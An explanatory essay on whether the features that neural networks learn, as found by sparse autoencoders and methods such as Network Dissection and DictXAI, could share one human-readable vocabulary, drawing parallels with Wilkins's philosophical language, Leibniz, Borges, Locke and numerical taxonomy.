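# Whether the features learned by neural networks can share one human-readable vocabulary

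## What features and labels are, and what a shared vocabulary would require

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such a program from its internal computations. Much of the work consists of splitting a network's internal activity into components, called features, and giving each one a short description in words, such as "tennis" or "the opening of a quotation". Researchers have mostly done this for one network at a time. A shared vocabulary would be a single human-readable list of features and their descriptions that applied to many networks. Whether such a list is possible depends partly on measurement and partly on what a feature is supposed to be.

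### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation with d numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. In large models, d is in the thousands. Each of the d positions in the list is, loosely, a neuron.

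The simplest vocabulary would have one entry per neuron, describing what the texts or images that make it respond strongly have in common. This works for some neurons, but many respond to things that have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and also to pictures of cars. An entry reading "cats or cars" would be of little use, and there is no reason to expect another network to pair the same two things.

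The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. In d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a network small enough to inspect completely, that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, it stored more than two. This works because overlapping directions interfere only when their features are present together, which is rare for sparse features.

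How far this carries over to large language models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough to give each feature its own, and that the methods researchers use to find features can turn up readable ones in a network without superposition. Finding readable features is therefore weak evidence for the theory of superposition.

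### Features as directions

Superposition says where the features might be hiding. The linear representation hypothesis says what form they take: each feature is a direction in activation space, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is a text and f(x) is the activation it produces. Each aᵢ is a direction that is the same for every text, and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in x. If a₁ is the direction for cats, z₁(x) measures how much x is about cats. Their example of a text is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". One would expect it to have sizeable weights on tennis, each of the two players, championship matches, events in England and decisive victories, and zero weight on nearly everything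 else.

The number of features M is much larger than d, so in general infinitely many sets of weights would give the same activation, and nobody could recover the features from f(x). Recovery becomes possible if at most K weights are non-zero for any text and the directions are reasonably spread out. Peng and his co-authors compare this to an ordinary dictionary. The directions are the words, M is the size of the dictionary, and K is the largest number of words that any one description needs.

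The vector that stores a feature in a network can differ from the vector that reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. Suppose the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product of the activation with (1, −0.75) reads "cat" without picking up any "happy", because the result is 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy direction. Anyone who wants to compare a feature between two networks therefore has to decide whether to compare the vectors that store it or the vectors that read it.

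The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept has a linear feature, and a weak version, in which only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. In a well-known exception described by Bereska and Gavves, language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and use it for arithmetic on days. A vocabulary entry for "Tuesday" would then be a position on that circle, which a list of directions cannot record well. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers have not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. They argue that a claim about a linear feature is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the test data. The claim that a network has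 a tennis feature depends on all four, and a shared vocabulary would have to hold while most of them varied.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the true directions in advance, if there are any, so researchers estimate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "latent" for the entry and "feature" for the concept it may stand for. This distinction is useful because a latent might not stand for any concept.

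A common design is the TopK autoencoder of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Write h for the activation. Then

z = TopK(E(h − b)),  ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a table of numbers that gives every latent a score for this activation. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero to produce the code z. The decoder D holds the dictionary, which has one direction per latent, and adds up the chosen directions, each weighted by its score in the code. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every activation. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² over a great many activations, without using human concepts at any stage.

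A toy example with invented labels shows the steps. Suppose each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has four latents, and k = 2. Let h = (4, 2, 0.5) and b = (1, 0, 1), so h − b = (3, 2, −0.5). For simplicity, suppose the encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of h − b with that latent's direction.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
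| decisive victory | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| championship | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| cats | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |

The code is 3 for tennis and 2 for decisive victory. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 1). This differs from the original by 0.5 in the last coordinate only, so the squared error is 0.25. Championship ranked third and was dropped because k is 2, so we can't tell from its absence whether the text concerned a championship.

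To judge a whole dictionary, researchers compare its error with that of a baseline that always guesses the average activation. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the dictionary's error to the baseline's. If b in the toy case happens to be the average, the baseline's error is 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25, and the explained variance is 1 − 0.25/13.25, or about 0.98. In practice, researchers sum both errors over many activations before dividing. Real dictionaries score lower than the toy case. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each of four language models of about a billion parameters and got values from 0.81 to 0.87, which means the dictionaries left 13% to 19% of the variation unexplained.

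The part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter a good deal. Gao's group trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, then replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions as GPT-4 ran. Its predictions worsened to the level the group would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

The other common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy dictionary, decisive victory and championship have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Paulo and Belrose count latents from two dictionaries as matched only if the similarity is at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder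 vectors, and if the best overall pairing of the two dictionaries puts them together for both sets of vectors. The threshold is a convention, but it is far above chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a similarity very close to zero.

### How a latent gets its label

A trained dictionary is an often very long list of unnamed directions, and people no longer name them by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure. They run 10 million tokens of text through the network and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of the pattern. One latent was active in passages about circling back, retreating and regression. The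 model's label for it began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentioned return and reversal.

Detection scoring then tests the label. A second language model gets the label and a batch of new passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the latent. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and Belrose, who used 100 of each, report an average of about 0.72 for their dictionaries of 32,000 latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, instead uses fourteen passages per latent, ten of them random. A random passage rarely activates a given latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would get about ten of the fourteen right. A score of 0.7 there is therefore much weaker evidence that the label is accurate than 0.7 on a balanced batch.

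The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were specific but predicted the weaker activations poorly, while labels based on the whole range tended to be too broad. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted particular passages, their ratings correlated moderately with detection scores (rank correlation 0.59). Some latents are also hard to label this way. One made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it.

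Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that a high score shows only that the description predicts when the latent is active. It doesn't show that the description is the only one that would do so, or that the latent plays the corresponding part in the network's behaviour. They also note that labels can score well even on random structure. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, cite researchers at Anthropic, an AI company that has done much of this work, who recommend treating automatic labels as hypotheses.

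### Why people want one vocabulary, and what it would take

The practical argument for a shared vocabulary is that it would reduce repeated work. Ognev and colleagues observe that each new model currently needs a new autoencoder, a new set of labels and new analyses that use them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at 200 dollars per million latents. At their prices, checking the labels with detection scoring cost about 5,900 dollars per million, some thirty times as much. Several groups have started training one dictionary for several models, and *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports one that still worked for a model added afterwards. The larger hope is that findings would also carry over between models. If a latent for some dangerous behaviour meant the same thing in every model, a monitor built for that behaviour in one model could be used in the next. *A Toy Model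 of Universality* (2023) warns that if networks don't settle on common solutions, much of the effort spent on small models may be wasted, and researchers should study the models they care about directly.

A vocabulary that did this job would have to satisfy three requirements, and it could fail any of them while satisfying the others.

- **Recurrence.** The same features have to turn up again, in repeated training runs and in different models. A latent can have an excellent label and still be missing from the next dictionary; Paulo and Belrose found many such cases between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, or seed.
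- **Naming.** Human words have to be able to pick the features out. Two networks might share a feature exactly, by every geometric test, without anybody having a word for it.
- **Fit.** The names have to go together in one list or hierarchy. Suppose every network had features for particular sports and also for kinds of event, such as victories and injuries. A flat list could hold them all. A tree could not do so neatly, because a tennis injury belongs under both headings.

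A definition of "feature" can accidentally decide whether features meet the naming requirement. Barez and colleagues use the word for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which makes a nameless feature close to a contradiction. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as the basic units of a network's representation, whether or not people can understand them. Only under the second definition could one find out whether features can be named.

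Researchers study the recurrence of features across models under the name universality. In its strong form, as Ronge and colleagues put it, all models necessarily converge on some fixed set of basic elements. That would justify the ambition that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) recalls from earlier work on image models, a "periodic table of visual features" for researchers to fill in model by model. In its weak form, features depend on the task, the data and the design of the network, so models that are alike in those respects end up with similar features. That would justify a vocabulary only for a family of similar models, and the vocabulary might need revision whenever the training data or the design changed.

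Papers define strong and weak universality differently, though. Bereska and Gavves, from whom Ronge's group takes the distinction, restrict even the strong form to models with similar tasks, data and training methods. Their weak form requires only common principles, and the particular features can vary. Their strong claim is therefore close to what Ronge's group calls weak, and their weak claim could be true even if models shared no vocabulary. Barez and colleagues instead distinguish models that converge on the same algorithms from models that converge on the same internal representations. Whether a paper's evidence for weak universality supports a shared vocabulary depends on which definition it uses.

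## Vocabularies fixed before looking at the data

The most direct way to give many networks one vocabulary is to write the vocabulary first and then look for its entries in each network. This is an a priori classification, in which someone names and arranges the categories before examining the things to be sorted. Researchers who have such a list can compare every model with it, so they don't need to match the features of one model with those of another. In the seventeenth century, several philosophers tried to draw up a list of this kind for all human knowledge, and some of the problems they ran into also arise when the list is for a neural network.

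### Wilkins's tables

John Wilkins made the best-known attempt in *An essay towards a real character, and a philosophical language* (1668). Wilkins, an English clergyman and the first secretary of the Royal Society, wanted a language that scholars, diplomats and merchants from different countries could use to communicate, and whose words would describe the things they named. He sorted all things and notions into 40 genera, then divided each genus into "differences" and each difference into species. A word starts with a two-letter syllable for the genus, followed by a consonant for the difference and a vowel for the species. Zi means beasts, roughly the mammals. Zit means rapacious beasts of the dog kind, and Zitα means dogs.

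The letters work like the digits of a catalogue number. Zibi, the word for an elephant, encodes 18.1.4, the fourth species of the first difference of the eighteenth genus. A reader who knows the tables can work out roughly what an unfamiliar word means. Jorge Luis Borges, in *The Analytical Language of John Wilkins* (1942), compared the word "salmon", which gives no information about the animal, with Wilkins's zana, which describes a scaly river fish with reddish flesh. But similar things have almost the same name, which makes them easy to confuse. Wilkins himself apparently wrote Gαde (barley) where he meant Gαpe (tulip).

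Wilkins's language depends on the tables in the second part of his book. He called this part "a regular enumeration and description of all those things and notions" that need names, in a passage reprinted in the Language Log post *A Real Character, and a Philosophical Language*. The tables run from God, the elements, stones and metals through plants and animals to family relations, courts, ships and the church. Wilkins believed that things had a natural order and that the purpose of philosophy was to set it out, so his language could be only as good as the philosophy it was based on.

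René Descartes had seen this difficulty almost forty years earlier. In a letter to Marin Mersenne of 20 November 1629, he observed that anyone can learn to name all the numbers in a day, because the decimal system generates them in order, and he imagined a language that did the same for ideas. He thought such a language would have to wait for the true philosophy, because without it nobody could list all human thoughts, put them in order, or pick out the simple ones that make up the rest.

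In papers of 1679, Gottfried Leibniz worked out how people might reason by arithmetic in a language of simple ideas. He gave each simple concept a number and multiplied the numbers to form compound concepts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, the rational animal, is 6. The statement "every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. If the simple concepts all have prime numbers, each compound can be split back into simple concepts in only one way, as Language Log explains.

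This scheme doesn't need a tree like Wilkins's, where each thing had to go in one place, because a product can have any factors. A tennis injury, which fitted badly into a hierarchy, would be the number for tennis times the number for injury. Leibniz and Language Log weren't writing about neural networks, but the scheme resembles the modern picture of an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Unlike a product of primes, which has only one factorization, a sum of directions has to be sparse before anyone can recover its parts.

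Multiplication also ignores order, so "A implies B" and "B implies A" would get the same number, as Language Log points out. It adds that Leibniz never seems to have got beyond suggestions for how the system would work. Above all, he needed a list of the simple concepts, which some linguists have since looked for in the vocabularies of actual languages. The arithmetic can't be used to check whether such a list is good, because the numbers would divide just as evenly if man were defined as a featherless biped.

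### Ray's complaint about the plants

Wilkins fixed the shape of his classification in advance, but its contents drew on observation as much as those of any other classification of the day. He recruited John Ray, the leading English botanist of the time, to compile the tables of plants, and Francis Willughby, with some help from Ray, to compile those of animals. The heading of his chapter on plants mentions the difficulty of enumerating and describing them.

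Ray complained in a 1669 letter to the naturalist Martin Lister that he had not been free to follow nature and had to fit the plants to Wilkins's system. He had to divide the herbs into three groups of nearly equal size, divide each group into nine differences that could each hold only a limited number of plants, and then arrange the plants in pairs. He thought the result was bound to be imperfect and even ridiculous. The biographical dictionary entry *Ray, John* also describes the three-part division as an arbitrary condition, and adds that the Oxford botanist Robert Morison criticized the tables more harshly than they deserved.

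The published book groups herbs by their leaves, their flowers and their seed-vessels. Many herbs have all three, so the groups overlap, and somebody had to decide which part of each plant would count. The group sizes had more to do with the language than with botany. If a word has one letter for the difference and one for the species, the number of letters limits how many of each a table can hold. A complaint similar to Ray's about the plant tables could be made about sparse autoencoders, whose designers choose the number of latents before training.

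Ray later worked out his own groupings of plants, using several observed characteristics at once. In a comment on the Language Log post, a modern historian of biology, also named John Wilkins, says the bishop's tables made Ray feel bad enough to do this.

Another weakness of Wilkins's language was that names had to change whenever the classification did. Ray included whales in his history of fishes of 1686, although he recognized their likeness to mammals, and in 1693 he placed them firmly with the mammals. In Wilkins's language, this correction would change the start of every whale's name from Za, for fish, to Zi, for beasts. Older books would then contain names that encoded a mistake.

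A fixed hierarchy can list the same entry in more than one place. Language Log gives the example of Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical papers. It lists tumours of the digestive system under both diseases of the digestive system and tumours by site, with a different number for each place. The entry also has an identifier that stays the same when the editors rearrange the hierarchy. A list of network features could use the same arrangement.

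### Borges's two claims

Borges enjoyed the oddities in Wilkins's tables, which divided stones into common, middling, precious, transparent and insoluble, and metals into imperfect (such as cinnabar and mercury), artificial (such as bronze), natural (such as gold), and filings and rust. He compared these with an imaginary Chinese encyclopaedia that sorts animals into groups such as those belonging to the emperor, embalmed ones, stray dogs, and those included in the present classification. He also cited a real library scheme from Brussels that put cruelty to animals in the same subdivision as duels and suicide. He concluded that every classification of the universe is "arbitrary and full of conjectures", because we do not know what the universe is.

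Wilkins's tables are both conjectural and arbitrary, which are different faults. They classed cinnabar as an imperfect metal, a conjecture that chemists could correct by discovering that it is a compound of mercury and sulphur. The division of stones into common, middling and precious is hard to refute in this way. It is accurate for a jeweller but useless for a geologist, and no fact about the stones determines whose needs the division should serve.

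Borges's reason supports his claim that our classifications are guesses, but not his claim that they are arbitrary. If we don't know what the universe is, we have to guess how to classify it, but a guess can be correct, and evidence can improve it. To show that classifications are arbitrary, he would have to show that no correct one exists. He raises this possibility separately, writing that we may suspect there is no universe in the unified sense of the word, but he doesn't argue for it. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because a classification can only be a guess if some classifications are better than others.

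Borges's distinction between conjectural and arbitrary classifications is also useful for neural networks. A vocabulary of features is conjectural if its labels could be wrong, which researchers who treat automatic labels as hypotheses already accept. It is arbitrary if a different list would have done as well and no measurement could show which was better. There would then be no single correct vocabulary to discover, but people could still share one by agreeing to use the same list, as libraries do. Borges wrote that our inability to know the divine scheme shouldn't stop us from making human ones, provided we remember that they are provisional, and he counted Wilkins's among the more admirable.

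### Scoring units against a list of visual concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied the fixed list to neural networks. They collected a large set of visual concepts, each with an English name, and tested every unit, or single neuron, in a range of image-recognition networks against all of them. The work predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, and it matches concepts to units rather than to directions. The networks were convolutional, so each unit scans the whole picture and produces a coarse map of where it is active. This map can be laid over an outline of a cat, for example, to see how well the two agree.

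The list, called Broden, combined several existing collections of labelled images. In most of these, people had marked the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Bau's team merged synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. They didn't need a hierarchy, because a pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They count 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but the team reports testing each unit on 1,197 concepts.

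To score a unit k, they first find a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. They then enlarge its map to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold. Call this region Mₖ(x) for picture x, and let L_c(x) be the region that people labelled with concept c. The score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one, so the score is called intersection over union. Both sums run over the pictures that have labels of the same category as c. The score ranges from 0, if the regions never overlap, to 1, if they always coincide. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest score.

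A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit's active region and the region labeled "cat" each cover 1,000 pixels in total. The unit counts as a "cat detector" if the two regions share only 77 pixels, because 77 divided by the 1,923 pixels in either region is 0.04. The other 92% of the unit's active region would be outside the region labeled "cat". Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

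The score also depends on how common the concept is. A unit's region covers only 0.5% of positions by construction, so a concept that filled 12.5% of all pixels could not score above 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if the unit's whole region fell inside it. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so a common colour could quite possibly fill that much. The method would then hardly ever find a detector for that colour, whatever the network had learned.

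### Comparing networks by their scores

Testing every network against the same list of concepts allows comparisons that would be hard to make if each network had its own vocabulary. Bau's group counted how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet, the deepest of their networks, had the most, and AlexNet, an early and much shallower one, had the fewest. Networks trained to recognize places had more than networks trained to recognize objects. Networks trained without human labels had many detectors for textures and few for objects. One of these, trained to colour in black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors because its input contained no colour.

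The totals do not show whether two networks share features. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time, but the detectors could have been for different concepts. Even units with the same label could be different features. Suppose two networks each have a unit labelled "cat", and each unit only just passes the test by covering 77 of the 1,000 cat pixels. One unit might respond to ears and the other to striped fur, and the two might never be active in the same place. The shared label therefore does not show that the units are the same feature. Someone would have to compare them directly, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

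Another problem is that the method looks only at single units. Bau's group tested how much this mattered by rotating the activations of one layer in AlexNet. A rotation mixes the layer's 256 units into 256 new ones without losing information, and the network's answers stay the same if the next layer undoes it. After a random rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. The group concluded that training tends to line up concepts with individual units.

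The same result makes comparisons between networks harder to interpret. If two networks represented the same concepts, but one aligned its concepts with individual units and the other spread them over several units, the second would appear to represent far fewer. This may have happened in one comparison, where batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, considerably reduced the number of detectors while slightly improving accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network's activations rotate freely during training. Testing the list against directions instead of units would address this problem, but researchers would first have to find the directions.

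### Fixing only the names

Researchers can also let the network learn its features freely and use a prepared list only to name them. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with a variant of CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. During training, they kept the numbers in the final vector from being negative and made the vector 72 times as long, with 55,296 numbers. In the resulting models, fewer than 1% of these numbers are above zero for a typical input, so each position in the vector can serve as a feature without a separate autoencoder.

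This did little harm to the model. The sparser of the two versions averaged 75.1% on six image classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP model. When given a caption, its first choice of picture was correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model.

Since CLIP processes text as well as pictures, its features can be named by running words through the model. Qin's team took the first word from each group of synonyms in WordNet, a large database of English, and added the 20,000 most common English words, which brought in informal ones, for a total of 98,619. They named each feature after the words that activated it most strongly, then compared those words with the pictures that most activated it from a sample of 80,000. For most features, the words matched the pictures. The feature for "dog" responded to photographs of dogs, abstract logos and pictures of text.

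The comparison covered only the strongest activations, so the names may fit weaker ones less well, as happened with Paulo and colleagues' language-model labels. Still, it is encouraging that a list compiled without looking at the network fitted so many of its features.

An earlier method, STAIR, fixed the features themselves in advance by giving the model one dimension per word in a vocabulary. Qin and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from representing anything the vocabulary doesn't cover. Their own model can learn such things, although the list of names won't have a good one for them.

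They also found that a feature can change its meaning during training. One feature first represented goatees, then the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally the footballer David Beckham. Its position in the vector stayed the same, so the positions are not a shared vocabulary. Two networks could share the words if someone ran the same list through both and found features that responded alike. Qin's team leave comparing concepts across different architectures to future work.

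### A fixed dictionary of inputs

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, take the list out of the network altogether. Their method, DictXAI, breaks down the input into components from a prepared dictionary and then measures how much each component contributes to the network's answer. For an image x, each dictionary element dⱼ is itself a small picture, such as a line at a particular place and angle. The method looks for weights αⱼ that minimize

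½ ‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ |αⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the weighted sum of elements reproduces the image. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets how strongly. One extra element, the residual, contains whatever the sum doesn't reproduce. The sum plus the residual equals the original image exactly, so the network's answer doesn't change.

There are several ways to measure a component's contribution. The simplest is to remove the component and run the network again:

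Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ)

where f is the network's output. To take an invented case, if a network gives a picture a score of 0.9 for being a 7, and a score of 0.3 once the horizontal stroke is gone, the stroke's contribution is 0.6.

DictXAI's dictionary describes inputs, so it can be applied to any network that takes the same inputs, however different the networks are inside. It can show that a network responds to horizontal strokes, but not that the network has an internal feature for them. Two networks could depend equally on horizontal strokes and represent them in unrelated ways. DictXAI can therefore be used to compare networks, but not to tell whether the same features recur in them.

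Schnake and colleagues compared a dictionary fixed in advance with one that an algorithm had learned from training images. They tested both on the same 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The fixed dictionary contained about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches defined by a formula, and the learned one contained 800 elements. The fixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 0.032, almost twice the learned dictionary's 0.017, even though it was more than twelve times as large.

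An advantage of Gabor filters is that each has a known angle, size and position, so researchers can plot an explanation along these scales. The learned elements look like pieces of pen strokes, and nobody has a formula for what they mean. The test also favored the learned dictionary, because its elements came from the same collection of digits, so the result doesn't show which dictionary would do better on other pictures.

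A fixed list works better where specialists already have one. Schnake's group studied a network that classified heart recordings as having a wide or narrow QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. They explained its answers with a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, many of them designed to describe these spikes. The explanations suggested that the network detected wide spikes and answered "narrow" whenever it failed to find one. If so, noise that obscured the spikes should push its answers towards "narrow". Moderate noise did, although extreme noise reversed the effect. A doctor could understand this finding without knowing anything about the network, and could see the danger that noise might make it miss a wide spike, which can be a sign of heart disease.

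Another experiment used a dictionary of measured profiles of 23 microbes to explain why two mixtures looked similar to a computer. With the raw measurements, the explanation attributed much of the similarity to microbes that were not in the mixtures. After filtering, it attributed nearly all of the similarity to species that the mixtures shared. This shows how useful a common vocabulary can be for comparing two ways of preparing data. Schnake and colleagues also claim that DictXAI allows direct comparisons between network architectures, but none of their three main experiments makes one. The method doesn't yet work on raw text, and the number of elements needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

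### What happens to features that are not on the list

Wilkins ended the second part of his book with a list of the kinds of things his tables didn't provide for. A fixed vocabulary for networks can't include such a list, because nobody knows in advance what the networks will have learned. The method determines what a researcher sees when a feature is missing from the vocabulary.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection gives a low score to a unit for an understandable concept if the concept is absent from Broden. They also had people check the labels in one network. In the highest of the five layers, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, against 91% of the labels written by other people. In the lowest layer, they accepted only 37%, against 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the lowest layer's result to Broden having too few colours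 and textures to describe what the units there respond to. A low count of detectors can therefore mean that a network is hard to interpret or that Broden lacks the concepts the network's units respond to. The high counts for networks trained on places are also somewhat doubtful, since much of Broden came from a collection of labelled scenes and may have suited those networks.

Sometimes the label chosen from the list is only close to what the unit detects. People described one unit as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered". Another unit responded to both horses and dogs, but the method keeps only the best label. A feature that Qin and colleagues call "British" responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, and the words that activate it most are mainly the names of cities. A person can see what the cities have in common, but a program that printed only the top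 word would name the feature after one of them.

DictXAI usefully provides a residual, which measures how much of the input the dictionary failed to describe, but the residual doesn't capture everything that is missing. Suppose the dictionary has a single element in the direction (1, 0), and the input is something unlisted in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the penalty on the weights, the best weight is 0.6, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). The residual correctly shows that something is missing, but the method also reports a substantial amount of the listed element, which may not be there. An unknown microbe that resembled a known one could produce the same error. Schnake and colleagues warn that a dictionary of known constituents can't capture contaminants that aren't in it.

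Schnake's group got their most impressive result with a dictionary learned from the data instead of a fixed list. They added a mark, such as a stripe or a small signature, to every training picture of the digit 6, so that a network could learn to recognize the mark instead of the digit. They then used DictXAI to learn a dictionary from the marked pictures, removed the elements that overlapped most with the mark, whose location they supplied, and trained a new network on the cleaned pictures. Its accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on pictures that had never had the mark. Someone drawing up a list of pen strokes beforehand would have had no reason to include a signature. In their comparison of methods, the group mark the fixed version of DictXAI as unable to discover new concepts and the learned version as unable to follow an expert's vocabulary.

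They suggest combining a fixed list for the known components with some learned elements for the rest. The learned elements would not have names at first, and some might need new words.

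## Classifications drawn from data, and what the data leave undecided

A list of categories written in advance will probably miss things. An alternative is to examine the things first and derive the categories from their similarities, as sparse autoencoders do when they learn their latents from activations. This seems less arbitrary than Wilkins's tables, but philosophers and biologists who tried it found that they still had to make choices that the data didn't determine.

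### Locke's gold and watches

In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke asked how far nature itself sorts things into kinds. He distinguished two meanings of the "essence" of gold. Its nominal essence is the idea that people attach to the word, such as a heavy yellow metal that melts and can be hammered into shape. Its real essence is the arrangement of tiny parts that produces these qualities. Locke thought that everyone knew gold only as a countryman knows the great clock at Strasbourg. He sees the hand move and hears the bell, but knows nothing of the wheels and springs.

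Locke argued that people sort things by nominal essences, which differ from person to person. A child counts anything with a shining yellow colour as gold, while other people also require a certain weight or malleability. But Locke didn't think people could combine any qualities they liked. Nobody who wants to talk about real animals combines the voice of a sheep with the shape of a horse. He thought that nature makes things alike, and that people decide where one sort ends and the next begins.

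Chemists have since learned to identify gold by the 79 protons in each atom, and would reject a heavy yellow metal that lacked them. This discovery answers only one of the two reasons that the philosopher Michael Ayers distinguishes behind Locke's view. Locke thought that an unknown structure couldn't determine how people use a word, and the structure of gold is now known. But he also thought that a real essence couldn't mark the boundary of a species without the help of a definition. Atoms with the same number of protons can have different numbers of neutrons, so chemists still had to decide which difference would separate one element from another. They had a good reason to choose protons, which largely determine how an atom reacts, but that reason depended on what they wanted the category to explain.

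Locke's example of watches is closer to the case of neural networks. Some watches had four wheels and others five, and some had a spiral spring where others had hogs' bristles. A watchmaker knew all these differences and still had to decide which of them made a different kind of watch. Researchers can likewise read every number inside a network without learning which differences should count. Locke expected artificial things to be easier to sort than natural ones because their makers know what they intended, but this doesn't help with a network's features, which nobody designed.

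### Counting every character

Some biologists hoped to avoid deciding which traits were important by comparing organisms on as many traits as possible. The French botanist Michel Adanson compared plants on a wide range of traits in *Familles des plantes* (1763). Two centuries later, Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath developed a computerized version in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). They recorded many traits for each organism, weighted every trait equally, calculated the overall similarity of each pair, and had a program group the organisms by similarity. Anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same groups, whatever they believed about the organisms beforehand.

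The result still depended on which characters were chosen. A whale is close to a fish if the list is mostly body shape and fins, and close to a cow if it is mostly bones, breathing and reproduction. Giving every character the same weight doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide whether five measurements of one fin count as five characters or one, and whether the lack of wings in two animals counts as a similarity.

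The groups also depend on how the program measures the distance between them. Suppose four plants have leaves 10, 12, 15 and 19 cm long, and a program makes two groups by repeatedly joining whatever is closest. It first joins the 10 cm and 12 cm plants, which differ by 2 cm. If it measures from the nearest member of a group, the 15 cm plant is 3 cm from this pair and 4 cm from the 19 cm plant, so it joins the pair and the 19 cm plant is left alone. If it measures from the furthest member, the 15 cm plant is 5 cm from the pair but still 4 cm from the 19 cm plant, so it joins the 19 cm plant instead. Both rules are sensible, and the leaf lengths give no reason to prefer either.

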